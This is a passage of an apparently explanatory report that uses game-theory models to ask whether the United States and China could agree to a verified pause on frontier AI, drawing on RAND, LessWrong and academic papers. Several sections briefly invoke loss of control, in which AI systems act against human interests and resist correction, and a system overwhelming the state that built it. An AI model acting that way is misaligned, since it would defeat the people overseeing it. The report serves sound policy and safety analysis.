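# Self-Interest, Shared Risk and a Verified AI Pause Between Rival Nations

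## What is a verified pause, and why might rivals refuse one?

Companies in the United States and China are racing to build more powerful artificial intelligence, and some openly aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically or militarily important fields. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them, and some of these researchers want governments to agree on a pause. Critics reply that no government will stop, however desirable a pause might be, because a country that stops loses to one that continues. A smaller group of writers argues that an unsafe race endangers every country, including the winner, so rivals could accept a pause out of self-interest if each can check that the other is keeping to it.

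### What would stop and what would continue

A pause would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. Developers would stop building anything more capable, but people would keep using existing systems, and safety research would continue so that it could catch up. Even some opponents describe a pause this modestly. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, thinks a pause is unworkable, but he grants in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that few credible people want to freeze all AI forever. The version he takes seriously is a coordinated slowdown of the most capable systems, beginning at agreed risk thresholds. The few actors able to build such systems would verify the slowdown among themselves.

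A verified pause is an agreed halt to building more capable frontier AI, with inspection good enough for each side to check the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts two public calls for a halt, which set different limits. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, asked developers for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model and already in use. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to prohibit superintelligence, which nobody has built, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. A verified pause is closer to the 2023 letter because it would also stop developers from building systems more capable than existing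 ones.

Two weaker measures are easily confused with a verified pause. A treaty might cap the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that a developer may use to train one model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap would not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving models. Companies might also hold finished models back for longer safety tests. That delays release, but capabilities inside the company can grow as fast as before, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes.

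Pauses also differ in how firmly they bind. In a voluntary pause, developers or governments promise to stop, and outsiders have to trust them. In a verified pause, each party accepts inspection, so a government can learn that its rival has cheated. Stopping the cheating takes enforcement, either through a penalty or by physical means. Finke describes a range of options. Under the weakest, a violator loses little except reputation. Sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council would be stronger. Under the strongest, the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Nobody has built such a system for AI, and without one, a pause depends much more on each side wanting it to last.

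### Why the United States and China

Most of the leading AI systems come from the United States and China. American developers produced 50 major models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A pause by both countries would more or less halt progress at the frontier for a time, but if either refused, everyone else's promise to pause would do little to stop it.

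The size of the AI gap between the United States and China affects what each thinks it would give up by pausing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. On that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, but later estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that a US government testing centre placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model of spring 2026, level with an American model eight months older. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar lag for China's GLM-5.3, though only for cybersecurity skills. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's average, arguing that Epoch dates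 models by public release while American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months.

Other measures suggest that the gap has almost closed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which the best American model scored 83.4 and the best Chinese one 81.1. Such percentages vary widely with the choice of test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published a little later, cites a different index on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent. The same article gives the newest estimate measured in months, a projection that the gap could widen to about nine because Washington has tightened the rules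 on renting chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Time is a more useful unit for judging a pause, and seven months, perhaps somewhat more, seems the most defensible figure for now.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and two games

The disagreement over whether rivals would pause is fundamentally about incentives, which game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can describe compactly. Roussel and colleagues start with two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather have company than sit alone in their favourite. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Suppose each friend gets 3 from company at their own favourite, 2 from company at the other's, 1 from sitting alone at their own favourite and 0 from sitting alone at the other's. If your friend goes to her favourite, you get 2 by joining her and 1 by going to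 yours, so you join her. She already gets 3, the highest payoff, so she has no reason to switch. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Meeting at your favourite is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two the friends will reach.

Now let the players be two governments, each of which can pause or race. In the tables below the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second the Chinese one, and 4 is best. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

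| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). China faces the same choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together.

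The stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, is named after a story about a group of hunters. They can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the two highest payoffs have changed places. Each government now prefers a joint pause to racing while the other pauses, perhaps because it thinks racing alone carries a serious risk of disaster for itself. There are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. A government that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing then gives it a payoff of 2 and pausing gives it 1.

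Inspection helps in different ways in the two games. Let *p* be the chance that the rival really pauses. In the stag hunt above, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. If being the only one to pause is more dangerous, so that the 1 becomes −2, *p* has to exceed four fifths. Good inspection can give a government that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than pausing at every value of *p*. A government certain that its rival had stopped would still race, so inspection helps only if the rival can respond to what inspectors find, for instance by ending its own pause. How inspection can help therefore depends on which table describes the world, and the two camps disagree about that.

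### The sceptics' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to win. He also warns of a volatile period around the arrival of superintelligence and a risk of self-destruction, and he expects that in a close race each side would drop its caution for fear of the other getting there first. His remedy is a healthy lead for the democracies, which would leave them a margin for error. He sees American leadership as the only realistic route to an agreement that keeps such systems from spreading. His argument is harder to answer than a denial of the risk, because he treats the risk as a reason to go faster.

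The think tanks put more weight on what China would do during a pause. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) answered the Statement on Superintelligence within weeks, in *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress*. According to Roussel and colleagues, he pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Pethokoukis argued that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) raised the same objection to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and added that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place.

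Most of this is an argument against stopping alone. It shows that 2 beats 1 in the right-hand column of both tables, which a defender of a joint pause can accept. A separate AEI post comes closer to the real difficulty by recalling that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them. That treaty had no inspection system, though, so the example shows the risk of relying on promises alone and is weaker evidence about promises that somebody checks.

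In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Amir doubts that rivals could verify a pause. He argues that governments increasingly tie AI to survival and military advantage, and that each would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had. Washington would not accept a freeze it could not confirm in Beijing, and Beijing would not freeze while American firms held a lead. Nuclear arms control worked because warheads need rare materials and visible plants, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, compute and talent, which are spread across the world economy, and inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a reactor. Amir would settle for limits that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal weapons and a crisis line between capitals.

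His evidence is weaker than his logic. He cites American chip controls, after which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced 7-nanometre chips within a year. But China never agreed to those controls and had strong reasons to defeat them, so the case shows how hard it is to hold back an unwilling rival. Two willing rivals checking each other is a different problem. The claim that nobody can inspect AI is a technical one, and frontier training does at least depend on very large data centres. His demand that a restraint serve each party's own interest is still sound, and the defenders of a pause say that theirs can meet it.

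### The argument from self-interest

Some of those defenders are hawkish on China. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily. He also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with Beijing might be possible if verification worked. His position makes sense if a country can win the ordinary AI competition but not the race to superintelligence.

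Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The danger falls on everyone. If one country loses control of a superintelligent system, its rival suffers as well.
2. The danger is large beside the prize. The expected harm from an unsafe race outweighs the winner's advantage, that is, how much better it is to build superintelligence safely first than to see the rival do so.
3. Governments believe this. Leaders act on the risk as they perceive it, and a danger they dismiss will not restrain them.
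4. Each can check the other, well enough and early enough to act on what it finds.
5. Enough countries take part that no outsider can carry on to superintelligence while the others wait.

The sceptics dispute different items on this list. Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is real but bets that a large enough lead makes winning safe, so he disputes how large the danger is relative to the prize. Amir disagrees about verification. Roussel and colleagues, who defend the argument, treat self-interest as necessary for a pause but do not claim it is sufficient, and they list poor verification among the things that could still make a pause fail. They also expect pausing to be rational under fewer conditions when there are more competitors.

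How much a pause relies on verification depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. A government convinced that any superintelligence built with present methods would destroy it has no reason to race. It would stop its own companies without waiting for a treaty, and would want inspectors in the other country mainly to protect itself from the rival's mistakes. A government that thinks the danger is small will race even under perfect inspection, unless cheating carries a penalty. Verification determines the outcome when leaders fear the race enough to prefer a joint halt but fear falling behind too much to halt alone.

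## When does a shared danger make pausing the better choice for each country?

A government will prefer a joint pause once it thinks the risk of catastrophe is high enough. That threshold depends on what it would gain by winning and what it would lose in a catastrophe, and a few simple models calculate it. Most of them assume two equally strong countries, which leaves out the American lead but makes the incentives easy to see.

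### The break-even risk

The simplest model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. The post treats the race to build nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, and the race to build superintelligence as a similar race with an added chance that the weapon destroys the country that builds it.

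Let *W* be what a country gains by building a superintelligence it can control. In the post's basic version, the loser of the race loses the same amount. Let *q* be the chance that the builder loses control, and *D* the harm that each country then suffers. If neither country builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters, because it can defeat later ones or prevent anyone from finishing them.

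Now take a country whose rival is pausing. It can pause too, and get 0. Or it can build, gaining *W* with probability 1 − *q* and suffering *D* with probability *q*, which is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average. Pausing is better when that average is below zero, which happens when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

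The payoffs and confidence figures below are this report's own calculations from the post's assumptions, using *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| What happens | Payoff at *q* = 5% | Payoff at *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The country builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The country pauses alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5 per cent risk, each country does better by building, whether the other pauses (0.50 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.40). The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries build. At 20 per cent, building alone has a negative expected payoff. Pausing together is the best outcome for each country, and the game is a stag hunt.

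The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. A country that has paused cannot retaliate once its rival's system is running. He concludes that deterrence cannot work unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. The post's author answers that the threshold is that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, and that the harm of losing to a rival does not affect the threshold. This is correct, because a country deciding whether to break a joint pause compares the status quo with building alone, and it doesn't lose the race in either case. But the harm of losing does matter if the country doubts that its rival has stopped.

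### How sure must each side be of the other?

Racing remains an equilibrium even when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If the rival is building, a country gets −1.8 by building and −2.6 by pausing. Pausing doesn't make the country safer, because the risk is 20 per cent either way, and if the rival's system works, pausing turns an even chance of victory into certain defeat. Building therefore remains the better response to a rival that builds for any value of *q* short of certain disaster.

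A country therefore needs some confidence in its rival's restraint before it pauses. In this model, building always improves its strategic position by (1 − *q*)*W*. Against a pausing rival it wins where it would have drawn, and against a building rival it gets even odds where it would have lost. The extra danger, *qD*, is a cost of building only if the rival would otherwise have paused. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

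*p* > (1 − *q*)*W* / (*qD*)

With *D* at 9, a country facing a 10 per cent risk, the threshold, has to be completely certain that its rival will also pause. At 12 per cent it has to be 81 per cent sure, and at 20 per cent only 44 per cent sure. A pause is therefore possible in theory but very fragile when the risk is slightly above the threshold, and can withstand much more doubt when the risk is much higher.

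These figures still assume that losing is only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, nothing interesting happens when losing is worse. That is true of the threshold, but the confidence each side needs does change. A government might well see subjugation by its rival as no better than a catastrophe, and the right-hand column shows the effect of that view.

| Risk *q* | Confidence needed if losing is worth −1 | Confidence needed if losing is worth −9 |
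|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Ash's fear of losing therefore means that inspectors would have to be much better, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the case where the rival is already racing. Two players decide when to deploy. The first to succeed takes almost the entire prize, but if the system fails, both suffer ruin, whoever deployed it. Because a player suffers the same loss from ruin whether it leads or follows, that loss cancels out when the player compares the two options. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as the loss from ruin grows. Tan also expects the race to continue after a disaster short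 of extinction, because the prize would still be there.

Tan explains that models in which cooperation is possible describe a choice made before the race begins, while his takes the opponent's acceleration as given. The same cancellation occurs in the last two rows of the payoff table, where the 20 per cent risk is present whether or not the country builds. This is good evidence that fear alone will not stop a race in progress, since an alarmed government with no assurance about its rival keeps going, but it is not evidence that the rivals would refuse to stop together. One of Tan's remedies, an agreement to share the winner's prize, also helps in the LessWrong model, because a smaller *W* lowers both the threshold and the confidence that each side needs.

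The cancellation also depends on the second builder adding no danger of its own. In a comment under the post, its author accepts that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might become the best choice whatever the rival did. For example, if each of two builders independently carried a 20 per cent risk, the combined risk would be 36 per cent. Building beside a builder would then be worth −3.24, while pausing alone would still be worth −2.6, so a country would do better to pause even if it were certain that its rival was building. Both risks would arise only if both systems ran before either could suppress the other, which Ash and Tan would not expect.

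Confidence in a rival depends partly on whether the rival would ever be willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both expressed stag-hunt preferences in January 2026, saying they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In their model, each of two firms suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model of firms may also fit the United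 States and China.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, reach a similar threshold from different assumptions in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Both have the same view of the stakes. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which stands for risks such as loss of control or war. If only one accelerates, the slower country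 finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If its rival is going slowly, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the game is what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt.

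For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the extra gain from accelerating is 2.4. With a shared loss of 1, a country expects 7.4 from accelerating alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it accelerates. With a shared loss of 4, it expects only 4.4 from accelerating alone, and joint restraint holds if each country is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back (2.4 divided by 4). This confidence matters because a country gains from accelerating whatever its rival does, but can avoid the shared loss only if the rival holds back.

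The cautious option in this model, however, is to develop AGI at the baseline pace rather than to pause. AGI arrives whatever the countries choose, and developing it at that pace causes no shared harm. The result therefore supports careful development more directly than a halt, and it fits the view that haste creates most of the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous at any speed has more reason to rely on the LessWrong model.

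Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Let *s* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. In each such round the countries earn an interim return from lesser advances. Let *r* be the amount by which joint restraint pays a country more, per round, than accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, joint restraint is stable when

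*r* > ((1 − *s*) / *s*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

With the same shared cost of 1 and 90 per cent chance that each round passes without AGI, *r* has to exceed only about 0.16 for joint restraint to hold. But *r* could easily be negative, because a country that accelerates can sell better products sooner. Ordinary profits might then end joint restraint that the danger alone would have sustained. Even with a shared cost of 4, joint restraint fails once accelerating alone earns a country about 0.18 more per round.

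The threat of retaliation makes cooperation more likely. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The shared cost is still 1, which made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both choose the same pace and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, keeping the bargain is worth 15 in total and breaking it 14.69, so both countries keep it. If the chance is 70 per cent, keeping the bargain is worth 6.43 and breaking it 7.26, so each country does better by breaking it.

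A threat to resume racing therefore works only while AGI is some way off, because once it is close, the cheat will probably have won before the punishment matters. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of reaching AGI is the same in every round, and suggest that later research let it vary. If that chance rises over time, as seems likely, governments have a strong reason to agree on restraint early and not to depend on retaliation once AGI is close. The threat also requires each side to notice cheating, which is why the RAND researchers call for ways to verify commitments.

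In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds breakthrough weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, badly aligned systems and proliferation. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about whether repeated dealings help, but in both of them a large shared danger makes cooperation easier.

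In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment instead of choosing once. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the most capable system gets ahead of it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both firms racing is one equilibrium, and both pacing themselves to match safety research is another. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not.

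Two risk thresholds separate these outcomes. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster per unit of time reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing stops being an equilibrium once that risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

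The LessWrong model has no counterpart to the zone in which racing disappears. That zone exists because, in the three-zone model, danger depends only on the most capable system, so a firm in front can make itself safer for a while by slowing down. That option matters more once one side has a lead. The three-zone model supports pacing more than a complete halt. It doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is, so it cannot show which zone the United States and China are in.

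### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

So far, *q* and *D* could take any value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants to race for military reasons is already committed to high values for both. They grant that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. They argue that a race on these terms is disastrous for the country that enters it.

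The earliest danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Washington could avoid this risk if Beijing did not recognise the threat, but then there would be no rival to race against. Washington could also try to keep the project secret, but that is hardly plausible given how many chips and how much power it needs. Or Beijing might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a very close race, with none of the safety margin that racers hope for.

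If the project survives, its builder may lose control of the system. A system that could overwhelm the armies of great powers could also overwhelm the state that made it, so losing control would be catastrophic. It would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability. Others would have time to match a gradual advance. A rapid jump would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control, and the race would draw money and staff away from that work.

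Winning the race would also make a coup much easier, because the people who controlled the system would hold the same advantage over their own country as that country held over its rivals. Winning might therefore destroy American liberal democracy, even if Americans raced to protect it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs for a country are 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a government is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. They argue on similar grounds that verification could be far from perfect and still keep both countries from racing.

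That optimism depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, which they chose for illustration. Their other example, in which the United States is on the verge of superintelligence, leads to the opposite conclusion. If the United States builds, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds instead, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Waiting is therefore twice as risky as building, so it builds. Although everyone in this example sees the danger as real, the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint before waiting became the safer choice.

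Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on how much governments value victory. A decisive military advantage makes failure worse and winning more valuable, so it raises both *D* and *W*. They assume that governments want security rather than dominance. Such a government gains little from victory beyond the safety it already has, so its threshold is low. The argument is therefore strongest against people who want to race defensively, to keep a rival from getting there first, and much weaker against a government that wants to dominate. It doesn't apply to those who expect AI to bring gradual military gains, but they have less reason to race for superintelligence.

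### How good is the prize, and how likely is disaster?

The ratio of *D* to *W* describes a government's appetite for risk rather than a fact about the world. A leader who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of destruction in exchange for otherwise certain victory. Nobody has measured this ratio for the leaders concerned, and modellers choose different values. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control does more harm than winning does good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives joint restraint a value of 1, catastrophe 0 and, as an example, winning 2. Winning is then as far above restraint as catastrophe is below it, so the LessWrong formula puts the threshold at 50 per cent, close to the figure Ash had in mind.

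Some people might value victory that highly. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing could see victory as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. The author replied that few government officials think in those terms, though heads of AI companies might.

The models also start from the assumption that neither country loses anything by pausing. If pausing lowered each country's payoff by 0.5, on the scale where winning is worth 1 and catastrophe −9, the threshold would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. The loss could come from reduced income or the burden of inspection.

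For *q*, the LessWrong post relies on statements by AI company leaders. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has said it is probably not negligible. The author infers that, given these leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible. Their statements give that inference limited support. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk can justify pausing only if a country is certain that its rival will pause too. The country could accept some doubt only if the risk were higher or it considered catastrophe even worse. The views of executives are also weak evidence of what the two governments believe.

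Both governments must also put the risk above the threshold. Suppose Washington puts it at 20 per cent and Beijing at 5 per cent, with the same payoffs as before. Beijing will build regardless of what Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will build too, although it would have kept to a joint pause. The RAND model rules out this case by assuming that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, an assumption that is listed among the model's limitations.

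The risk may be lower when only one country builds, because it could take more care. Suppose that *q* is 5 per cent for a lone builder and 20 per cent when two compete. Building alone is then worth 0.5 to a country, pausing alone −1.4 and building together −1.8. Each country now wants to build if the other stays out and to stay out if the other builds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Neither country wants both to build, but each hopes that the other will be the one to stay out, so a joint pause is no longer stable on its own. Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead relies on the belief that a country well ahead can be cautious.

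A successful pause could also weaken each country's reason to keep pausing. If safety research succeeds during the pause, *q* falls. Once it drops below 10 per cent in the running example, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would gain by breaking the pause. Without penalties, self-interest would thus let the race resume while the chance of catastrophe was still almost one in ten. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable needs another way to make the pause last longer.

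### Countries are not single minds

This analysis treats each country as a single player with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and the LessWrong post sets aside politics and personalities. But the people who decide whether to build may not share their country's payoffs. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear would endanger the public but benefit whoever ends up in control. If a leader valued victory at 5 and the country valued it at 1, the leader's threshold would be 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the country.

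Ordinary citizens probably have the opposite bias, since they would suffer fully from a catastrophe and might see little of the prize. The LessWrong post cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. This doesn't show support for a treaty, but it suggests that an American government could find a pause easier to defend at home than military competition alone would imply.

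A government may sincerely want to pause and still fail to stop a company that expects to profit from carrying on. A rival estimating *p* therefore has to judge both whether the other government wants to stop and whether its companies will obey.

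## What changes when one country is ahead?

Whatever persuades one of two equally strong countries to pause should also persuade the other, but the United States and China are not equal. American developers lead by about seven months, so a joint pause would preserve their lead, and China might gain more than the United States by breaking the pause. Several models of unequal races capture this temptation, but their results differ on whether a lead makes the race safer and whether it helps if both sides know how large the lead is.

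### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work extends. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

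Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so the probability that its system works is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gains by overtaking only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, safety doubles to 0.4. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

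This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for caution. It also shows how much the leader's caution depends on the follower, since the leader cuts corners only to avoid being overtaken. A leader can therefore make itself safer by reducing the follower's fear of losing, as well as by developing AI faster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, which they call a curse of too much information. For two teams with *μ* = 1 at full enmity, their formulas put the risk at 50 per cent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and at 67 per cent if each knows only its own or both know everything. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0 per cent if neither knows any capability, 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know everything. Ignorance is safest in both cases, but open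 knowledge is safer than private knowledge among milder rivals.

### Does it help to know the size of the gap?

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model includes a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. Teams have no reason to skimp on safety when decisiveness is zero, because the winner is random, but they are tempted to when it is very high, because the smallest advantage settles the race.

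When rival states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is wide, because the follower has little chance of catching up, but they may cut safety drastically if it is narrow. In a simulation with high enmity, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness exceeds about 6 on the model's scale, and safer below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending.

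Their best-known historical example is the missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but stayed out of a race in which everyone could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The missile case shows that a country that thinks it is behind will build faster, whereas the model is about skimping on safety.

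The result complicates a verified pause, because inspectors checking that a rival has stopped might also learn how good its systems are. If the pause then collapsed when superintelligence was nearly within reach, two close rivals would resume racing with the knowledge that makes cutting corners most tempting. But secrecy also makes restraint harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to later research, so their result is a weak argument against inspection. It better supports having inspectors report whether a country has stopped without revealing how good its systems are.

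### A choice between pausing and racing

Neither of these models offers the players a pause. Roussel and colleagues add one, in a model with four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and economic strength. It is 0 when the two countries are equal.
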